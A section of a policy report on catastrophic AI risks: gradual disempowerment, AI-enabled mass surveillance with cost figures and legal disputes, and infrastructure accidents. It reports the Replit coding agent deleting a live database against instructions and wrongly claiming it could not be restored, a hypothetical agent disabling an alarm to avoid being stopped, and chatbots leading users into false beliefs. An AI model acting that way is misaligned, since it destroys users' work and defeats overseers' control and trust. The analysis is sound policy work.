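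A government inspector may answer to the leader who wants a loyal AI workforce. Chan and colleagues warn that officials could also use badly designed controls to slow every company except a favoured one. A law could reduce both dangers by requiring inspection reports to go to the legislature's audit office as well as the supervising agency, and by protecting employees who take evidence to either. Davidson and colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a loyalty hidden in one model wouldn't give anyone control of all those systems.

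## Assessing gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of their institutions without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen through ordinary decisions by companies, governments and individuals to use AI instead of people. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, later accepted a version as a position paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. In this scenario, people lose influence because institutions no longer need them, even if the AI does exactly what its users ask.

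### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more of their influence may come from the fact that the systems need people to function. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and a government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. No society has ever run without human labour, so it is hard to tell how much of people's influence comes from their labour.

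In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced most workers, they would lose their wages and, unless governments redistributed income, much of their spending power. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want. A firm that required human approval for every decision might also lose customers to a rival that let AI decide faster.

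The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI writes, selects and passes on much of what people read, an ideology could keep spreading even while it damages the communities that believe it.

States depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, which is also the basis of the argument about coups. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process, in which nobody has to give an illegal order. A government that runs its offices and police with AI needs less cooperation from the public, so it has less reason to earn it.

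Losses in one system can then make the others harder to correct. Voters might ask the state to protect wages by taxing automation, but companies that profit from automation can spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. Even a successful remedy can create a new weakness. If the government pays everyone an income out of AI profits, people can afford to live, but they come to depend on a government that depends less on them.

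In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people are well off but have little say in how society develops. In the extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. The extreme outcome requires much more to go wrong, since a wealthy population that still had working courts and elections could protect its food supply.

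### From automation to weaker voters

The effect on taxes shows how an economic change could become a political one. Suppose a government raises $200 billion a year, with $120 billion from taxes on wages, $30 billion from taxes on company profits and $50 billion from other sources. AI then replaces so many workers that total wages fall by two thirds, and wage taxes bring in only $40 billion. The government makes up the difference by collecting $110 billion from profits, mostly from a few AI companies.

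The budget hasn't changed, and public services may even have improved. But a general strike now threatens 20% of the government's revenue, down from 60%. The finance minister has more reason to worry about an AI company moving abroad than about a strike.

| Link in the chain | Evidence so far | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces total wages | Fewer young US workers in exposed occupations, but no economy-wide job losses | AI may not be the cause, and new kinds of work may appear |
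| Lower wages shrink the wage tax base | Follows from how wage taxes work | Total wages would have to fall first |
| The state depends less on workers | Follows for revenue, if other taxes replace wage taxes | The state may still need people as officials, police and soldiers |
| Voters lose bargaining power | An analogy with states that live on oil revenue | Votes may keep their force whoever pays the taxes |

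Kulveit and colleagues base the political part of their argument on research into "rentier states", which get much of their income from sources such as oil. These governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and people who pay little tax tend to participate less in politics. The analogy is suggestive, but Norway was an established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions that exist before the money arrives seem to matter a great deal.

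Retired people are another difficulty for the argument. Most don't work or pay tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could fairly reply that pensioners live in states that still need other people's labour, so pensioners' influence doesn't show what would happen if states needed nobody's. But then no existing country can settle the question. The political link has the weakest evidence in the chain, and without it the argument describes a serious economic problem but not a loss of self-government.

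### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of US payroll records from the company ADP. The study followed a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over.

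Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the other groups. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15%.

Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to assist their own work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no evidence of widespread job losses. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

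They don't claim that AI caused the gap, and other economists have offered different explanations. After the first version of the study came out, economists at Google blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Harvard's David Deming says he suspects remote work, because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, although graduates are more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

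Some of these explanations fit the data better than others. The gap persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjust for remote work and for how sensitive an occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates peaked. Rising unemployment among all young people doesn't rule out an additional effect in exposed jobs. But the gap shrinks when the economists adjust for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP records, which overrepresent large firms. AI is a plausible partial cause, but we can't tell from the data how much of the gap it explains.

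Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on taxes would be small. If these young workers would otherwise have earned 2% of all wages, a 19% shortfall would reduce total wages by only about 0.4%. The larger concern is that firms that train few beginners today will have fewer experienced people in ten years, which would give them another reason to automate senior jobs. Kulveit and colleagues predict this kind of cycle, in which the expectation of automation discourages investment in people. But the same figures would also fit an ordinary adjustment in which young people move into other occupations.

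### Job displacement as an extreme risk

At a US Senate hearing in 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal suggested to OpenAI's Sam Altman that he might have had jobs in mind when he called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence. People on Twitter mocked the remark. In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone says the mockery was reasonable, but thinks job loss and the threat to humanity's existence may be more closely related than they seem. If AI did almost all work, people might have too little power to secure the resources they need to survive.

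Her argument depends on three assumptions, which she calls debatable: AI becomes better than people at most cognitive tasks, companies automate most economically valuable work, and people fail to keep high-level control over the AI that does it. A reader of her post doubted that AI could take over most human thinking, because new technology keeps creating new kinds of thinking, such as programming, which didn't exist 500 years ago. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines automated narrow tasks and left people to do the more complex ones, while sufficiently general AI could learn the new tasks as well. Which side is right depends on how general AI becomes, and we can't tell that from today's employment figures.

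Whittlestone also points out that the usual remedies, such as a universal basic income, would give people without jobs money to live on but wouldn't replace the influence they had as workers. She suggests asking whether people should keep certain jobs, such as some in politics and infrastructure, because those jobs carry power. On this view, the number of lost jobs is a poor guide to the danger. Automating 20,000 posts in a country's courts and tax offices might affect who governs it much more than automating a million warehouse jobs would.

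### Deference in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied a more personal kind of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. An AI model rated whether each conversation could lead the user to believe something false, or to hand over a moral judgement or a decision that depended on personal values.

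Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those on software development.

Some users had already acted on what the chatbot told them, ending relationships because of conspiracy theories it had endorsed, or sending messages it had written and immediately regretting them. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs that users had acted against their own values. These are probably underestimates, because users who regret something don't always return to tell the chatbot.

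The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, where moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been deferring to AI more, but different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. The AI grader's accuracy is another reason for caution. Its ratings were within one level of a human's over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a "moderate" case that the grader called "mild" counts as agreement.

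None of this measures influence over society, since someone who lets a chatbot write a break-up message has the same vote as before. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two may be connected, because people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and if they defer to it, more of what the economy and culture produce will reflect the AI's judgements. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

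### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues that people would notice what was happening and fight back. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse and leave out feedback that would slow it down. People, he says, interpret new technology, form movements and demand laws. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

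Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and believe that people can still intervene, but they worry that competition will make this difficult. A country that restricts AI to protect people's influence may fall behind countries that don't, and a company that does the same may go out of business.

Whether people notice their disempowerment probably depends on what they are losing. Mass unemployment would be hard to miss, but people could more easily overlook a loss of judgement. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked disempowering them. Jedlička's argument makes a quiet, unopposed slide into powerlessness seem much less likely, but it is only partly reassuring because he expects major social conflict instead.

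### Whether aligned AI could represent people

If AI reliably does what people want, it might defend their interests better than they can. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would represent individuals and keep up with fast-moving decisions. A delegate could read a 900-page bill overnight, explain how it would affect a particular family and help thousands of similar families organise.

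A delegate couldn't restore the bargaining power that people had because they were needed. Suppose a thousand companies each tell a perfectly obedient AI to cut labour costs, and each AI succeeds. However well it negotiates, a dismissed worker's delegate has little to offer an employer that no longer wants the worker's labour. Delegates would therefore help most while people still have votes and property to bargain with.

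Ordinary training may not produce good delegates either. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, an AI that scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing its highest-scored answers made little difference to the share that were disempowering. A developer who wanted a delegate to protect its user's judgement would therefore probably have to train for that specifically.

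### Slow and broad harms

Gradual disempowerment would fail California's single-incident test, but a slow process can still end in a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as people losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and permanently lacking any realistic means of regaining it. This definition doesn't depend on how quickly the loss happens. Gradual disempowerment also may not be very slow. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 40% chance that humanity would cede control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that led to human extinction. His estimate is far from a consensus.

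It is much harder to establish that people could not regain their influence than that they would lose it. A country that automated its tax office could hire people again, at least while some people still remembered how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues explain why reversal might become difficult, but they don't show when it would become impossible, and they list the search for such tipping points as an open research question.

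The objection that the risk is too broad is stronger. A company would not know what to do about an entry that covered jobs, art, friendship, law and government. Deciding which forms of influence matter also involves political values, since people disagree about how much say workers, shareholders or voters should have. Some losses may not matter. Sharma and colleagues point out that people who navigate by GPS instead of the stars have lost a skill but not control of their lives. A usable entry would have to name particular functions, such as courts, policing, tax collection and benefits.

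### What an entry could require, and of whom

No test of a single model could detect the whole risk, but parts of it are measurable, and different organisations hold the information.

Developers could test whether a model makes value-laden decisions for users or helps them reach their own. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions, so regulators could ask every company to use the same ones. After release, developers could report how often severe deference occurs, by topic, without exposing anyone's conversations. They could also report how much of their models' use replaces human work and how much assists it. Anthropic already publishes such figures, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues used them in their study.

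Government agencies that use AI would need different duties. A benefits office could be required to keep enough trained staff to run the service without AI and to give a named official the power to overturn the AI's decisions. A law that binds only developers of frontier models couldn't impose these duties, so legislators would have to put them in ordinary administrative law.

At the national level, Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it. AI's share of GDP would be hard to calculate when people and AI work on the same product. A finance ministry could more easily publish the shares of revenue that come from wages and from the country's largest AI companies.

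These figures would be a poor basis for blocking a model's release, since no single developer controls them. They could trigger a public review, for example if wage taxes fell from 60% of government revenue to below 40%. The review could consider higher taxes on AI revenue or a requirement that humans make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect such measures to work mainly as stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading measures that cut further into their profits, and because a country acting alone could lose business to countries without them.

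## Assessing mass surveillance

A government that depends less on its people's work may still fear their protests, and general-purpose AI makes watching for protests much cheaper. Mass surveillance means monitoring a large part of a population without grounds to suspect each person. States have done this for decades, so an assessor has to determine what the newest models add.

### The cost of reading

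Collecting information about people was already easy. Phones record where their owners go, banks log payments, and data brokers sell much of this data. The hard part was interpreting it. Software could search messages for the word "strike", but it would return messages about bowling along with those about union meetings and miss anyone who avoided the word, so somebody had to read the results. A language model can read everything collected and answer open-ended questions, such as who in a town persuades other people to join protests.

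Suppose a government holds the messages of ten million people who each produce 5,000 words a day, for a total of 50 billion words a day. Someone reading 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour shift, so reading everything would take about 417,000 shifts every day. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about 0.75 English words per token, the same text comes to about 67 billion tokens a day.

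OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model it released in April 2025. Prices change often and vary widely between models, so the table also shows the daily cost at higher prices. The wage is an assumption.

| Who reads the 50 billion words | Cost per day |
|---|---|
| People, at $100 a shift | About $41.7 million |
| A model at $0.10 per million tokens | About $6,700 |
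| A model at $1 per million tokens | About $67,000 |
| A model at $5 per million tokens | About $333,000 |

Even at the highest of these prices, the model costs about three cents per person watched, less than 1% of what the human readers cost.

This calculation leaves out the work of getting the text, transcribing calls, storing everything and matching accounts to people. Encryption keeps many private messages out of the government's reach unless it breaks into phones. Writing a 100-word note on each person would add about 1.3 billion tokens of output. Output usually costs several times as much per token as input, but the notes would still be a small part of the bill.

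The model's errors matter more. Suppose 100 of the ten million people are planning violence, and the model flags 99 of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The police would have about 100,000 innocent people on their list, roughly a thousand for each person actually planning violence. Reading one day's messages from everyone on the list would take about 4,200 shifts. A police force that has to produce evidence in court might find such a list nearly useless, but a government that mainly wants people to be afraid could tolerate the false alarms.

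### Documented uses in 2025 and 2026

Security agencies rarely describe their methods, so the public evidence comes mostly from developers, officials and court cases. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts, probably from China, whose users wrote sales pitches and corrected code for a social media monitoring tool. The users claimed that the tool sent reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services. It appeared to run on other companies' models, including an open one from Meta.

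In October 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts apparently linked to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a tool that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of trips by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The report is good evidence of what the user wanted to build, but it doesn't establish that a security service used such a tool. It also covers only the users OpenAI caught. If a government ran an open model on its own computers, no developer would have a record of it.

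There is evidence from democracies too. In March 2025, US State Department officials told reporters that they would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. The reviews would cover far fewer people than a whole population, but the department could revoke the visas of those flagged.

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and do some kinds of intelligence collection. Neither fact shows that any agency used a frontier model for mass surveillance of Americans.

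### Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department

Those terms led to the best-documented dispute between a developer and a government over surveillance. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

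On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He called the company's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

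Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) why a promise of lawful use wasn't enough. Under current law, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei objected only to domestic surveillance and supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so his limits offered people outside the United States much less protection.

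On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes.

In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She also found that the company didn't meet the first statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". In September, the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, which covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains,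 the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation in this sense, whatever the motive. According to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble.

The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*). In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed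 rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and neither case depended on whether AI surveillance of Americans is lawful. But the D.C. Circuit's decision could discourage developers from training models to refuse domestic surveillance, since developers that do so could now lose defence contracts.

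Anthropic's contractual limits were also weaker than the argument over them might suggest. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The version of Claude for national security users scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. Even if the department had accepted the clause, Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply.

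### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of publicly backing Anthropic's stand, according to Fortune (2026). The first version, quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), allowed "all lawful purposes" but ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. This wording left the gap Amodei had described, because it didn't exclude personal data bought from brokers, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted, citing Axios.

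After widespread criticism, the two sides agreed to new wording, though they hadn't formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it on March 3. The new wording prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with data the government has bought. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

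The amended text is clearly better, but its effect depends heavily on how "intentionally" and "deliberate" are interpreted. Suppose an analyst buys location records for two million phones and has a model examine them all to find one foreign agent. The department could say that it was deliberately tracking only the agent, while a critic could say that it had deliberately monitored two million people to find him. The clause doesn't settle which description is right, and few outsiders would learn that the question had come up.

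OpenAI has better means of checking than Anthropic had. It supplies the models only through the cloud, runs the safety software around them itself and has security-cleared staff involved in the work. OpenAI says this lets it verify independently that the department respects the limits, and that it could end the contract if the department broke them. However, those staff work for OpenAI, which would lose a customer if it reported a breach.

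### What the law prohibits

The EU's AI Act has prohibited several surveillance practices since February 2025, for companies and public authorities alike. Article 5 bans:

- collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build face-recognition databases
- using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer someone's political opinions, religion, race or sexual orientation
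- scoring people on their behaviour or character in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- identifying people in public places by their faces in real time for law enforcement, except for specified purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack

These bans don't fully cover inferences from text. If a police force used a language model to infer the political opinions of ten million people from their posts, the ban on biometric inference wouldn't apply, because posts aren't biometric data. The ban on scoring might apply if the police then rated people and treated them worse as a result.

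The larger gap is in Article 2(3), which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private contractor runs them. A domestic intelligence service could therefore use AI in ways that the Act forbids for the police. If the service gave its system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act would apply, because the system would no longer be used exclusively for national security. The developer of a general-purpose model sold to the public would still have duties, and should consider risks to privacy under the EU Code, but it might know very little about how an intelligence service uses the model.

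Privacy law fills only part of this gap. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't cover national security, and a separate directive governs how police use personal data. The European Convention on Human Rights does apply to intelligence services. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have strong safeguards, including independent authorisation. It found that the United Kingdom's safeguards had been inadequate.

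In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location history from a phone company. Agencies have continued to buy similar data from brokers. The House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. California's SB 53 adds no protection, because it doesn't list surveillance among the risks it covers and it excludes lawful federal activity.

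Many rules on surveillance limit how a state gathers information. But AI can help a state learn far more from information it already holds, so a government could greatly increase its surveillance without collecting anything new.

### A catastrophe in itself or a means to repression

A government that read ten million people's messages every day would commit a grave wrong even if it never arrested anyone. People would stop discussing certain subjects, and journalists would lose sources. But this harm is hard to compare with the deaths of thousands in an attack, and a later government could reverse some of it by ending the programme and destroying the records.

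The harm becomes much greater when a state acts on what it learns. In Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live, police used a data platform to pick out people for investigation. In one week in June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and jailed another 706. The main harm came from the camps, but the platform helped the authorities fill them quickly.

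Xinjiang is also evidence against listing surveillance as a frontier AI risk, since the police did all this before modern language models existed. And surveillance alone doesn't keep a government in power. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a large network of informants for a population of about 16 million. The regime collapsed that autumn anyway, after huge protests that its forces didn't suppress.

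AI might have changed the outcome in East Germany by identifying the organisers before the crowds formed. The government would still have needed people willing to arrest them, unless AI had replaced those people too. Replacing those people with AI is also the danger in coups and entrenched rule. Mass surveillance is therefore best understood as a tool that becomes catastrophic when it helps a government suppress the courts, journalists and opponents who could otherwise stop the repression.

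One reason to give mass surveillance its own entry, rather than cover it under power concentration, is that a surveillance programme may run for years before a government uses it to entrench itself. Courts and voters can end the programme more easily during those years than afterward.

### Whether public law is the right instrument

Many people who worry about surveillance think rules for AI developers are the wrong remedy. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that supported Anthropic in court, writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's privacy shouldn't depend on closed-door negotiations between a company and the military. He wants Congress to pass privacy protections. Hegseth's complaint about a veto comes from the opposite side but also has some force, because nobody elected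 Anthropic to decide what the government may do.

Developer rules are also easy to get around. When Anthropic refused the department's terms, OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within a day. The cost calculation used the price of a small model, and a state could run an open model of that size itself. If a small model is enough, a developer could also argue that reading messages in bulk isn't specific to the most advanced models, and surveillance might then fail the EU's capability test.

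These are good reasons to put the main prohibitions in public law. A legislature could require a warrant before an agency buys personal data, or before it uses AI to compile profiles of people it doesn't suspect of anything. Such a law would bind the agency whichever AI model it used.

But a government that wants to watch its opponents may also control the legislature, and it can keep the evidence of a breach secret. Developers hold some of that evidence, so a law could require them to tell a legislative oversight committee about each model they adapt for a security agency and the restrictions they removed. It could also let a security-cleared inspector, independent of the agency, examine records such as the risk scores that Anthropic couldn't see. Neither measure would let a company veto a lawful operation.

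Requiring developers to make their models refuse to help with mass surveillance would be harder to reconcile with current public law. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a US company that complied could lose its defence contracts for doing so. Congress would first have to change the procurement statute, or at least exempt refusals that another law requires.

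## Assessing infrastructure accidents without an attacker

In an infrastructure accident, an AI system that helps run power, water, health care, transport or finance makes an error, and the service fails or harms people. Nobody has misused or attacked the system, and its operators could still switch it off. Unlike a coup or a surveillance programme, the accident serves nobody's purpose. The hypothetical grid failure that killed 80 people is an example.

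Bengio and colleagues divide the risks from AI malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. Of the two, only loss of control is on the standard list, and accidents appear in the EU Code only as an example.

### Accidents, attacks and loss of control

The usual safeguards against cyberattacks do little to prevent accidents. A developer can train a model to refuse to write malicious code, and an operator can keep intruders out of its network, but neither stops a model from making mistakes in its assigned work. Safeguards against loss of control help more, because staff need to be able to overrule the system. But switching the AI off helps only if someone notices the error in time and the plant can run without it.

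Suppose an AI agent sets the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant. Unsafe water could reach homes in several ways:

| What happens | Category |
|---|---|
| The agent relies on a faulty sensor and adds too little chlorine | Accident |
| An intruder feeds the agent false readings, so it adds too little chlorine | Cyberattack |
| Staff tell the agent not to change the dose during maintenance, but it does so anyway | Unclear |
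| The agent disables an alarm so that staff won't stop it from changing the dose | Loss of control |

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. The agent also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data, which could have been another mistake or an attempt to mislead him. The customer could still stop the agent, so it hadn't escaped his control in the ordinary sense. Lawyers could disagree about whether disobeying his instruction counts as "evading the control" of a user under SB 53.

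One workable test is whether the model acted against the means of control, for example by hiding its actions or disabling an alarm. Investigators would need detailed records to apply this test, and even those might not show why an agent ignored an instruction. A developer could assess such cases under both headings, because withholding permission to make dangerous changes from the agent is one of the main safeguards for both.

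### How one error reaches many places

Most software failures stay local. Engineers worry more about common-cause failure, in which a single fault disables several systems that were supposed to fail independently. Suppose 30 water utilities each have a 2% chance of a serious software failure in any year. If their systems are independent, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in five billion. If all 30 depend on one model, and the only danger is a flaw that stops them all, the chance that all 30 fail together is 2%. Both cases average 0.6 failures a year, but a utility that fails alone can borrow staff and equipment from its neighbours.

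Using several suppliers reduces this risk, though perhaps by less than buyers expect, because models trained on similar data may share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models picking at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Answering test questions is very different from running a power grid, but the result is a good reason not to treat a second model as an independent check.

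Automated systems can do a lot of damage before anyone works out what is wrong. In August 2012, faulty trading software at the US firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. No AI was involved, and staff had the authority to stop the software, but they couldn't find the fault quickly enough. Requiring a person to approve every action an AI takes would give up much of the speed that made AI attractive, and someone who approves hundreds of actions an hour isn't really checking them.

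Testing can't cover every situation either. If 12 conditions affecting an electricity network can each be normal or abnormal, such as whether a power line is in service or how cold the night is, there are 4,096 combinations. With conventional control software, engineers can at least read the rules it will follow in an untested combination. A model learns its behaviour from data, and there is least data on the rarest combinations, which include some of the most dangerous.

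### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

The best precedent for a common-cause failure on this scale is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which didn't involve an AI error. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sent out an update to Falcon, software that companies use to protect their computers. According to the company's *Executive Summary* (2024), Falcon expected 20 input fields, the update supplied 21, and the mismatch crashed the computers. CrowdStrike had stress-tested the feature in March, and the four updates it had sent out for the feature since then had worked as expected.

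Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were widespread because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. CrowdStrike had only about 15% of the security software market in 2023, according to a Gartner figure in Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

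Staff had to repair each computer by hand, which took some organisations days. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used internet scans and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were relevant to patient care, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring fetuses. Among the disruptions timed by scanning hospitals' internet addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than two days.

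The study didn't measure injuries or deaths, and some hospitals may have found ways to keep working. Tully and colleagues know of no organisation that can monitor the country's hospital technology in near real time. So even after such a visible outage, nobody has a reliable count of the patients it harmed.

There are better estimates of the financial cost. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion among the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. About a quarter of them were disrupted, losing about $44 million each on average. Health care companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, compared with $860 million for airlines. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has an interest in high estimates, and its figure comes from a model rather than from companies' accounts. But the figure leaves out smaller companies, most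 foreign ones and knock-on effects, so the full cost was probably higher.

Insurers covered only a small part of this. Parametrix expected them to pay between $540 million and $1.08 billion, and Fortune (2024) reported two other estimates, $300 million to $1 billion and $400 million to $1.5 billion.

If a frontier model had caused these losses by making the same mistake, they would not have met SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, because the law's list of conduct does not include an honest error in an update. The losses might also not count as damage to property. They far exceed the $1 billion threshold, but the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes them as lost revenue and increased expenses.

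CrowdStrike has since added checks on the number of inputs. It also releases updates to one group of computers at a time and gives customers more control over when they receive them. AI developers could release new versions of their models in the same way. This would work well for catching an error that crashes a system immediately, but a new version that gives a dangerous answer once in every 5,000 cases might reach every customer before anyone noticed a pattern.

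### AI-related outages in 2025 and 2026

AI systems have since caused or contributed to some smaller failures, though the cause is often disputed. One of the clearest cases involved Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision. The company said so many requests arrived at once that staff fell behind, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo's software isn't a general-purpose model, though, so this is only indirect evidence about frontier AI.

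A larger outage a month earlier is easy to misclassify because it involved an AI system, but according to the company affected, an AI error didn't cause it. The outage hit Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, on November 18. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to detect automated visitors, and a file that supplies the model with data had grown beyond the size its software could accept. Engineers at first suspected an attack, but Cloudflare says a database change caused the fault.

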